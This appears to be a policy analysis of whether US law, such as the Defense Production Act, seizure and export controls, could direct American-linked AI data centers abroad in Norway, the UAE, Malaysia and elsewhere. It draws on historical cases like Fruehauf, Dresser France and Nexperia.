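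Companies abandon American projects too. TD Cowen analysts estimated in March 2025 that Microsoft had dropped 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe within six months, largely because it had decided not to support more of OpenAI's training, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. An announcement is weak evidence of future capacity in the United States or abroad, but there is often little other evidence for the foreign sites in the table.

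### Why build abroad?

A company that only wanted to build quickly and cheaply would have little reason to leave the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years of operation. The UAE ranked first, only 3.5% ahead of the United States, followed by Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. This ranking leaves out the war with Iran. In a scenario where a long war delays construction by a year and raises insurance and building costs, the UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

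The ranking depends mainly on how soon the chips can start working. The study estimates that it takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs an American site about $543 million, or more than 5% of its roughly $10 billion value. The delay postpones most of that year's revenue (nearly $200 million a month at full capacity) rather than eliminating it, but money that arrives later is worth less.

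Other costs matter less than one might expect. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the value of the American site by $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would reduce it by $338 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up around 80% of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference.

These figures are better for comparing causes than for predicting what a particular project will earn. The model assumes a favorable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States, and excludes early site selection and permitting, the stage when local opposition often harms projects. A 100-megawatt site is also too small for frontier training today. The ten countries do not include Norway, Malaysia, Portugal or Japan, so the model cannot be used to explain why companies chose them.

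The United States could easily lose its advantage. If its projects took a year longer, it would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The wait for a grid connection can already reach seven years in Northern Virginia, as it can in Germany, compared with under three in Malaysia. Many American developers avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas turbines, but large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

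Local politics could add further delay. Brookings reports that some counties have moratoriums on new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing with bipartisan support. In October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide ban, according to a headline next to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest bans will pass. So far, developers have mostly been able to move to a friendlier state rather than go abroad.

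Customers are often a better reason to go abroad. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, which is more than the UAE's location advantage over the United States. A slower or costlier country can therefore be worth choosing if a company earns more there. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users when OpenAI announced its agreement with Tata. eWeek's *OpenAI's Tata Tie-Up Puts 100 MW of AI Compute on the Table* (2026) attributes the deal to proximity to those users and to business customers' data residency requirements, under which their data must stay in the country.

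Governments also offer money. India has a twenty-year tax holiday for data center operators, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than half a billion dollars for an eligible 100-megawatt site. That is about as much as a site would gain by opening a year earlier. Few subsidies are that large. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer help with planning and grid access, and relief on energy costs from 2027, but several still have no private investor, according to Verdict. Stargate UK was planned for one of these zones, but OpenAI paused it despite the promised help.

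### Which work runs abroad?

Running a finished model for users, known as inference, gives faster responses when the data center is nearby, because each request has to travel there and back. Brookings considers this a good reason to put inference close to customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the delay is not yet important for most AI services, though it will matter more for uses such as live translation and industrial robots. If they are right, data residency rules and power supply currently influence where inference goes more than response speed does.

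The labs' largest clusters are in the United States, although training should in principle be easier to send abroad than serving users. No user is waiting for a response during training, so it can happen wherever there is enough power and the chips are closely connected, which Fortune gives as a reason for Johor's growth. But big projects have so far been quick to build in the United States, and copyright law may discourage training in some other countries. Brookings also warns that a foreign training site would expose model weights and other secrets to theft or sabotage.

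There is no public confirmation that a US lab has trained a frontier model outside the United States. British ministers have acknowledged that the UK is unlikely to become a leading location for sites that train frontier models, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. The plans for India and Loughton were to serve local customers. Narvik could in principle train models or serve customers once it is running.

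This silence is only moderate evidence that no such training takes place. Labs seldom disclose where they train a model, and a site with an unknown tenant could be used for training. Nusajaya has slightly more computing power than Epoch AI attributed to Project Rainier at the end of 2025, so it is large enough for serious training.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Brookings counts inference for research as part of developing a frontier model, since labs constantly run models to test ideas. A foreign site that never hosts a training run could still contribute to the next model, either by running some of this research or by serving customers so that US machines can be used to develop it.

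The share of AI computing that goes to inference is uncertain. The International Energy Agency finds that energy use has shifted "decisively" toward inference, and McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027, as Brookings reports. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear in a 2025 study, because higher demand could also lead labs to train larger models. If inference comes to dominate, the share of American compute abroad will probably rise, even if every training cluster stays in the United States.

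### How close are the host states to Washington?

Norway, Britain and Portugal are members of NATO, and Japan and South Korea have their own defense treaties with the United States. India, Malaysia and the UAE have no such treaty. The largest working site in the table is in a country with no formal obligation to help the United States in a crisis. The British sites have stalled, even though Britain is one of the closest US allies.

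Defense treaties with the United States have not stopped allies from acting against American technology companies. In 2023 Norway's data protection authority fined Meta a million kroner (about $100,000) a day over its use of personal data for advertising. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted user backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option there. A 2021 South Korean law forced Apple and Google to allow other payment systems in their app stores. Portugal applies the European Union's digital rules, under which the European Commission fined both Apple and Meta in April 2025.

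India's record is the most relevant to data centers. Its central bank requires companies to store payment data in the country, and in 2021 it barred Mastercard and American Express from taking on new customers there for not complying. Malaysia has moved closer to the US on chips. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to export American AI chips, after US officials raised concerns that some were reaching China.

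These were all disputes over privacy, competition or trade, in which the companies could pay, comply or leave. None was about which government could direct a data center's work, so they show that a host is willing to defy an American company, but not that it would defy an American president. They do suggest that even friendly governments expect American companies on their soil to follow local law.

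Phillips-Robins and colleagues nevertheless consider democratic allies safer hosts than the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and are in a volatile region. This judgment also supports their proposal for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure. They acknowledge that allied governments doubt American reliability and that some are looking for other partners. France and the UAE, for example, are planning a joint AI data center that would cost more than $30 billion. They also warn that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI compute could probably do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline.

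## Can US law command a data center on foreign soil?

US law gives the president strong powers over companies in the United States but few over property abroad. US orders to a foreign data center may also conflict with the host country's. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data center. Whether a claim gives a government real control depends on its means of enforcement, its agreements with other countries and the company's cooperation.

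### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the DPA, the law that *AI 2027* relies on, gives the government two powers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) calls priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, the government can place a "rated order", which a company generally has to accept if it normally supplies the product or service. The company must fill the rated order before its ordinary ones and put the same rating on the orders it sends to its own suppliers.

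The allocation power goes further by letting the government decide how companies use materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a company reserve capacity, limit how much goes to a particular use, or divert a facility from one purpose to another. A national project would mostly need the power to divert facilities. But under the same rules, allocation is reserved for shortages that rated orders can't solve, and no company will be made to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. The plan in *AI 2027* to take the trailing labs' data centers for the leader's benefit would plainly violate that second limit. The department could amend its rules, but neither power transfers ownership. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953.

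The Defense Production Act probably covers AI compute. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that AI chips are essential to national defense and scarce enough for the government to claim priority over other buyers. Dodge was thinking of new chips for a public cloud, and taking over a working data center is a bigger step. Still, Title I applies to services and facilities as well as materials. According to a Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) presentation, the Commerce Department has authority over any of these that the president has not assigned to another department.

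The president may first have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet the military's needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out both findings. The statute requires them before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. One rated order for cloud computing might not need them, but an order covering the compute of every leading lab probably would.

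Rated orders bind companies inside the United States, including foreign-owned ones such as Core42. But priority ratings have "no legal authority outside of the United States", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Military assistance programs with other nations and international organizations*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has the same words, so this is the government's settled view of its own power. Nscale in London or Khazna in Abu Dhabi could treat a rated order as an ordinary offer to buy.

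The United States has tried to fill this gap with security of supply arrangements, under which it can ask companies in partner countries to put American defense orders first. The Department of War lists arrangements with Norway, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, but none with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or Portugal. In Norway and Britain, companies can also sign a voluntary code of conduct, promising to make "every reasonable effort" to give those orders priority. If a company has not signed, the department can ask the country's defense ministry to ask it to join or to help with the order anyway.

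The Congressional Research Service describes these arrangements as non-binding. They are also reciprocal, so Norway could ask for priority from an American cloud company during a compute shortage. They may work well for a late shipment of aircraft parts, but an allied government would probably be more reluctant to help displace a data center's customers for a year.

The US government can spend money abroad more easily than it can enforce orders there. Title III of the DPA lets it buy goods and subsidize production, and since late 2023 British and Australian companies have counted as domestic suppliers under that title. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a large sum for the DPA, but it would not pay for the first gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi.

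### Are the powers in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is temporary, and Congress has recently been renewing it for months at a time. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025, followed by two short extensions to September 2026. The next stopgap bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extended the act to December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap four weeks before the end of September. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that he was still using the DPA on October 22, to expand petroleum capacity.

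The powers were therefore in force at the beginning of December, with about a week left. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes negotiations on December 3 over a package that would include the annual defense policy bill. The previous year's defense bill extended the DPA, so this one would be a natural place for another extension. A lapse would be awkward but probably brief. The act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War, and the Pentagon managed with other laws.

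A longer renewal could come with new limits. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years but allow the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would not be much of an obstacle to a national project, because presidents often declare national emergencies and one who was ready to merge the country's AI labs would readily declare another.

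### Why American statutes usually stop at the border

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption strictly in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Company* (1991). Ali Boureslan, an American citizen working in Saudi Arabia for a Delaware company, said that his supervisor had harassed him because of his origin and religion, and that the company had then fired him. The Court held that the civil rights law he relied on did not protect him in Saudi Arabia, even though it contained broad language about commerce with places outside the country.

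Congress changed the law within months. It extended protection to American citizens working abroad for American-controlled companies, except where compliance would break the host country's law. Congress can therefore apply its laws to American companies overseas whenever it chooses, although in this case it did not require them to break local law.

*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) added the question of what a statute is mainly concerned with. Australian investors sued in New York over losses on shares they had bought in Australia, arguing that the underlying fraud took place at a mortgage company in Florida. The Court ruled that a statute does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates that it does. It then decided that the securities law was mainly concerned with the buying and selling of securities in the United States, so the alleged conduct in Florida was not enough.

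The DPA lets the president give orders to "any person" capable of carrying them out, but similarly general words did not help Boureslan. The government's better argument would be that it is applying the act within the United States, by giving an order in Washington State to Microsoft, an American company, and letting it decide how to comply. Microsoft could answer that the act is concerned with the performance of contracts, which would take place in Norway. That answer became somewhat stronger in 2023, when the Supreme Court held in *Abitron v. Hetronic* that the conduct a statute focuses on has to occur in the United States.

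There seems to be no ruling on how this applies to the DPA. Judges tend to defer to presidents on national defense, and a company with billions of dollars in government contracts may prefer not to sue. jhallard also argues that a government that is determined enough can rewrite its own laws. That is right as far as American courts are concerned, but a new US statute, like the existing one, would have no authority over the police in Narvik.

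### Orders to an American parent

The most practical way for the US government to control a data center abroad is through its American parent company. If the foreign site is only a branch, it is legally part of the parent, so an order to the parent also covers the branch. Companies more often set up a local subsidiary, which is a separate legal person and usually a national of the country where it is registered. In that case, the US government orders the parent to use its control of the subsidiary by instructing its managers or replacing its directors. If the parent refuses, the government can fine it and punish its executives in the United States.

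The United States has long used this method to stop foreign subsidiaries from trading with its enemies. The sanctions on Cuba apply to foreign companies that Americans own or control, and a 2012 law makes American parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' dealings with Iran. But a subsidiary can obey these prohibitions by doing nothing. Cases in which the US government ordered a foreign subsidiary to produce something for it are much harder to find.

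The closest recent example is from April 2020, when President Trump invoked the DPA against the manufacturer 3M during the COVID-19 pandemic, and his administration asked the company to bring in more respirators from its factories abroad. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million over three months, mostly from China. It had needed China's approval to export an earlier batch of 10 million. Pressure on the parent company worked, but with the host government's permission and for goods that could leave the country.

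A hyperscaler could act faster than 3M did. A factory needs local workers to agree to load the trucks, but cloud companies assign work to machines by software, often from another continent. Engineers in the United States could probably move a foreign cluster to a new task without help from anyone at the site, and the host government might not find out until other customers complained.

### The CLOUD Act as a model

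Congress has already passed one law about data centers that explicitly applies abroad. In 2013, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant for a suspect's emails, which Microsoft was storing in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 2016, relying on *Morrison* and the presumption against applying US law abroad. Congress passed this law, the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), in March 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Court dismissed the case as moot the next month.

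The CLOUD Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. It also lets a provider challenge some demands that would conflict with another country's law, if that country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. Richardson and colleagues note that China and several other countries also compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

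Congress could pass a similar provision for computing capacity, requiring American companies to make available any machines they control, in any country. This would settle most of the argument in American courts about whether the law applies abroad. It would help less with the practical problem, because computing capacity differs from data in ways that favor the host state.

Microsoft can copy an email from Dublin to Seattle in a moment without removing the original, so nobody in Ireland sees anything missing. Once the copy arrives, the Irish authorities can no longer prevent the disclosure. A training run, by contrast, may occupy a cluster for months, displacing its previous users and requiring electricity, cooling, network connections and people to replace broken parts. The host government therefore has plenty of time to notice and intervene.

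The results of the work are easier to move than the data center. A project could regularly copy a model's weights to the United States by cable, and would then lose only the most recent part of a training run if the host state cut off its access. It would lose even less on research experiments that take a few hours each. An American order could therefore be useful for a while even if the host state eventually stopped it.

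### What the host state can do

International law lets states make rules for their nationals abroad, but it does not let them enforce those rules on another state's territory without consent. US marshals can't enter a data center in Johor without Malaysia's consent to check that its operator is obeying the president. The host state has police nearby who will carry out its courts' orders.

Resistance to a US order would probably begin in court, where a customer who had lost computing capacity could sue the local operating company for breach of contract and ask a judge to make it restore the service. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for obeying orders under the act, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists this protection among the few provisions that never expire. But a Norwegian judge applying Norwegian law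 has no duty to respect it. The local directors could also face personal liability if they harmed their company to please its American owner.

Some governments can forbid compliance. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 allows a minister to prohibit companies in the country from obeying foreign measures that damage British trading interests. Parliament aimed the law mainly at the United States.

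In an emergency, a host state can go further and take the site. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 permits emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. Norway has had a law on military requisitions since 1951. During Malaysia's pandemic emergency, declared in January 2021, a temporary ordinance let the authorities take possession of land, buildings and movable property. Governments wrote these laws with vehicles, warehouses and hospital beds in mind, but the wording is often broad enough to cover servers.

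A host state may not need any of these powers if it can cut off the electricity. A site that draws 50 or 100 megawatts can't run unnoticed, and backup generators usually have enough fuel for only a day or two. But cutting off the electricity is crude and would also hurt local customers, and it would only let the host stop the machines. To use them for its own purposes, the host would need passwords, software and technicians, and an American operator could lock it out.

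### Fruehauf in France, 1965

Governments have fought over foreign subsidiaries before, and the host state has usually prevailed on its own territory. In December 1964 Fruehauf-France, a trailer manufacturer about two-thirds owned by Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck company Berliet, which was going to sell them to China. The United States had an embargo on China, and in January 1965 the Treasury ordered the parent company to stop the sale, so it told its subsidiary to cancel.

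Berliet refused to release the company from the contract. The French directors, who were a minority on the board, then asked a commercial court to intervene. They argued that the damages would ruin Fruehauf-France and put more than 600 people out of work. The court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision, holding that the company's interests came before those of its majority shareholder. The Treasury accepted that the parent had lost control and did not punish it.

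The case is a good guide to what might happen if an American parent told a Norwegian or Indian subsidiary to break its contracts with local customers. A court could appoint someone else to run the subsidiary, which would also give the parent an excuse in Washington for not carrying out the order. The comparison is weaker on technical grounds. A French administrator could finish the trailers with French workers, but much of the control over a data center's machines would lie in software run from the United States, so a court could block the American order more easily than it could restore the old service.

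### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

Seventeen years later the Reagan administration tried the same thing on a larger scale. It opposed a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, it banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under license. European governments were furious because they wanted the gas and the jobs.

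Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had contracted to build 21 compressors for the pipeline. Its parent told it to stop. On August 23 the French government requisitioned the company's services under a 1959 defense ordinance, which legally required it to deliver, and a few days later a Soviet ship loaded three finished compressors at Le Havre. The Commerce Department retaliated by barring Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. According to accounts from the time, the parent also cut off the subsidiary's access to the engineering data on its computers in the United States.

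Britain used its 1980 act to forbid four companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, from complying with the ban. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an owner in Houston, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, but then refused to deliver them because they were going to the Soviet Union. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered the company to deliver them or pay a daily penalty.

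The Dutch court regarded Sensor as Dutch, whoever owned its shares, because the company had its seat in the Netherlands and existed under Dutch law. A 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States supported this view. The court also considered whether the sale threatened American security or had direct effects in the United States, and found neither claim strong enough to justify the ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

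Of the three disputes, the Dresser France dispute most resembles a fight over a data center. The French state could make the company deliver hardware already in France, but it could not make Americans supply the data and parts needed for the next order. A cluster of AI chips depends on outside support far more continuously than a finished compressor. France was also defending a sale that its own industry wanted, whereas an allied government might not care which American company used a cluster, or might support the national project. The judgment in *Sensor* does not show that a foreign court would block a US order that its own government approved of.

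### Nexperia, 2025

The most recent case concerns Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its owner, Wingtech, was under American trade restrictions. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia would move its technology and production to China. His order let him block or reverse management decisions for a year.

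At the request of other Nexperia executives, a court in Amsterdam also suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian. Wingtech still formally owned the company but could no longer run it. The Dutch government had not seized any machines, and the factories in Europe kept working.

The Dutch authorities had much less success with Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, China, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. On October 4 the Chinese government blocked exports from the plant. Local managers told employees they did not have to follow instructions from the Netherlands, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to the plant. Car factories in several countries ran short of parts. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after talks with China, but the court's measures against Wingtech stayed in place.

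Each government thus controlled the part of the company on its own soil, and each could withhold what the other part needed. An American headquarters with a data center in an unfriendly host state could end up in the same position as Nijmegen. Local managers could ignore its orders, and its only recourse would be to withhold support. The analogy is imperfect because a cloud region, unlike packaging machines, may need instructions from headquarters to run.

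The same dispute also suggests that, for a data center in an allied country, Washington may accomplish more by asking the host government than by ordering the owner. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted to avoid the trade restrictions. The United States had no legal power to remove him, but the Dutch authorities did, and they had their own reasons to use it.

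### Why a seizure stops at the border

If orders to companies are unreliable, the US government might try to take ownership of the machines, but this would work poorly for those already abroad. Courts in most countries accept that a foreign state can take property on its own territory, but they don't accept that its decree can change who owns property in their country. If they did, any government could seize assets around the world by passing a law. Courts are also reluctant to enforce another state's public law, including its taxes and penalties.

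American courts apply the same rule to foreign governments. After its 1958 revolution, Iraq confiscated the property of its murdered king, Faisal II, including money and shares he held in New York. In 1965 a federal appeals court refused to give the decree any effect on the New York assets. A Norwegian judge could cite that decision if the US government claimed to have nationalized a computing cluster near Kristiansand.

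English courts have disagreed about whether a close ally deserves an exception. In 1942 a judge gave effect to a decree by Norway's government in exile taking over Norwegian shipping interests. He stressed that Britain and Norway were fighting the same war and that the decree provided for compensation. About ten years later, in a case about a Dutch wartime decree and gold held in London, another judge refused to follow that decision. A national project that promised to pay the owners in full would have a better chance than Iraq had, but it could not count on winning.

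The government could get around this problem by taking over the American parent, whose shares are in the United States, and leaving the foreign subsidiary's ownership unchanged. Spain did this in 1983, when it expropriated the shares of the Rumasa group. The House of Lords later allowed the companies, by then under the Spanish state's control, to sue in England over their trademarks. But owners who see such a takeover coming can act first. Before France nationalized Paribas in 1982, the bank's management helped friendly investors gain control of its Swiss subsidiary. Even if the takeover worked, the US government would only become the parent of a foreign company and would face the same difficulties Fruehauf did.

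### One order, three sites

Suppose the Commerce Department ordered every American company to devote its AI clusters to the national project for a year, ahead of all other customers.

At Øvrebø in Norway, the order would go to CoreWeave, which runs the site and presumably owns the chips. CoreWeave could reassign the machines from the United States within days. If OpenAI is the main user, as Globaia's data suggest, and is part of the project, hardly anyone would have a reason to sue. If the order displaced European customers, they could sue in Norway, and CoreWeave would have to choose which government to obey. Norway, an ally with a supply arrangement, would probably try to negotiate first, but the order would work only as long as Norway tolerated it.

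At Narvik, the order would bind Microsoft, which rents the capacity, but not Nscale, which probably owns the chips. Microsoft could still comply, because it already has a right to use the machines, and Nscale and its lenders have little reason to care what runs on them if the rent arrives on time. But Washington would get only what Microsoft's contract allows. It would have to pay Nscale or ask the British and Norwegian governments for help to extend the lease, add capacity or, unless the contract permits it, hand the machines to another lab.

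Stargate UAE would be the hardest of the three to command if, as seems likely, G42 owns the chips. The US government could order OpenAI, as the tenant, to run the project's work on its share. But G42, which is close to the Emirati leadership, would still control the site, and the US has no supply arrangement to invoke. The order would be almost unnecessary if the Emirati leadership agreed, and if it refused, OpenAI could only stop using the site and, depending on its contract, stop paying for it.

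Humain's own data centers in Saudi Arabia may have no American tenant, in which case the US government could direct the order only at suppliers such as Nvidia.

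## Can export controls reach what a legal order cannot?

Humain needs Washington's permission to receive Nvidia's best chips, even if it has no American tenant. Export controls apply to the chip wherever it goes, so they affect foreign owners and operators that a US order can't bind. But the controls mostly let Washington withhold chips, and a national project would need the power to direct those owners and operators.

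### How a chip stays under American rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the items covered include everything inside the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located". An American-made server is still covered after it has been resold overseas and moved to another country.

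Nvidia has most of its best chips made in Taiwan, so their origin alone might not bring them under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). But the EAR also cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend the EAR further, to items made abroad that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Taiwan's chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so a chip can fall under US rules without ever having been in the United States.

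Whether a covered item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The rules apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Saudi company might therefore need approval from the US government to sell its covered chips to another buyer in Saudi Arabia.

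Exporting the most advanced AI chips to China, most of the Middle East and several other groups of countries requires a US license, but exporting them to Norway, Britain, Portugal or India does not. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses worldwide, but the Trump administration never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026. Washington therefore has no license to suspend for chips sent to Narvik or Sines. It would first have to create a license requirement, which it can do quickly by issuing a regulation or writing to the manufacturer. In August 2022, a letter to Nvidia was enough to restrict sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China.

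### What a license contains, and how it ends

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, a license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and a significant change requires new approval. The bureau can also attach conditions, such as the logs and inspections reported for the Gulf. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on chips for China requires the exporter to certify that American customers have enough supply and that the sale won't delay their orders. It also provides for customer checks, testing and limits on remote access.

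Conditions are less useful for supervising a site once the chips are installed. Chavez argues that they give Washington fairly little continuing control over, or even knowledge of, how a data center operates. He also describes a problem he calls drift. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, some extra power and cooling, and another building. Each change could look minor and seem to comply with the rules, but together they would produce a much larger site that no American official had reviewed as a whole.

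The government can easily end a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* lets the bureau revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and the bureau can stop a shipment at any stage. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke the rules. According to a notice in the bureau's *Export Administration Regulations*, it may also act because the United States has since acquired an interest in the transaction, including a foreign policy interest. The bureau can also take away a company's export privileges with a temporary denial order, but these orders are for preventing an imminent violation, according to the eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

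Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. A president would therefore face far fewer legal obstacles to cutting off a foreign data center than to directing it under the Defense Production Act. In May 2024, the Commerce Department used its export control power to revoke licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei.

### The November 2026 rule

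For years, Chinese companies that were not allowed to import American chips could lawfully rent them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

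The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

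The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One H100 scores about 15,800, so 760 of them would reach the threshold, which is about 0.1% of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to the Nusajaya site in Malaysia. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked data centers, because their capacity counts together.

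The rule also requires a license when an operator that imported chips for permitted work later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if the operator had no part in the original export. The bureau is thus regulating what a foreign company does with machines already in its data center, which goes much further than earlier export controls on AI chips did.

Data centers that already served such customers face a more modest penalty. They have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions", by which the bureau threatens to withhold their next chips. Its legal claims about past arrangements may not hold up, and Morrison Foerster calls several of them contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19.

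The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. New chips at Nusajaya will therefore need a license unless they are for an American company. The exemption could gradually make more foreign compute subject to American orders, because an American operator in Johor can now get chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

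The department will also consider penalizing countries that tolerate evasion, through import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. These threats are meant to influence what happens inside data centers by putting pressure on the states that host them. But their purpose is to keep Chinese customers out, and the rule does not let Washington choose who should use the machines instead.

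Enforcement has been uneven. According to Reuters reporting summarized by Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licenses, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau replied that licenses for Chinese-owned companies had been required since 2023, but it had needed to issue guidance in May 2026 to make this clear.

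### Chips that report where they are

One proposed remedy is to have chips report their own location. In the usual method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which is signed with a key stored in the hardware. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. This is precise enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen, but not to distinguish neighboring Gulf emirates.

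The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install, but it has firmly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips.

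The November 2026 rule instead relies on companies to investigate their customers and report to the government. The bureau does not list location checks among the rule's main changes. For now, monitoring depends on arrangements with particular companies, such as G42's pilot system in the UAE.

Location reports would help Washington enforce a ban, but they don't reveal what a chip is computing or provide a way to stop it. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new digital permit every few weeks to keep working at full speed. Such permits would greatly strengthen Washington's power to deny access to computing, because it could shut down machines already installed. They would also give every foreign buyer a strong reason to look for another supplier.

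### Suspending the license of a 200-megawatt site

Suppose a foreign state company owns a 200-megawatt data center and has a license for 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, of which 60,000 have arrived. It rents most of the delivered chips to an American lab and uses the rest itself. The host government refuses to make the site available to the national project, so the Commerce Department suspends the license.

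The example resembles the two finished buildings of Stargate UAE, except that G42 currently receives chips under a temporary exemption. Washington would first have to withdraw that exemption or let it expire in April 2027.

| Stops at once | Degrades over months | Keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the other 40,000 chips, including any in transit | The number of working chips, as spare parts run out | The installed chips, with local power and cooling |
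| Shipments of replacement chips under the license | Security and reliability, if the supplier withholds updates and repairs | Software already on the machines, and open-source tools |
| Lawful resale of the chips where it needs US approval | The site's standing against data centers with newer chips | The owner's own work |

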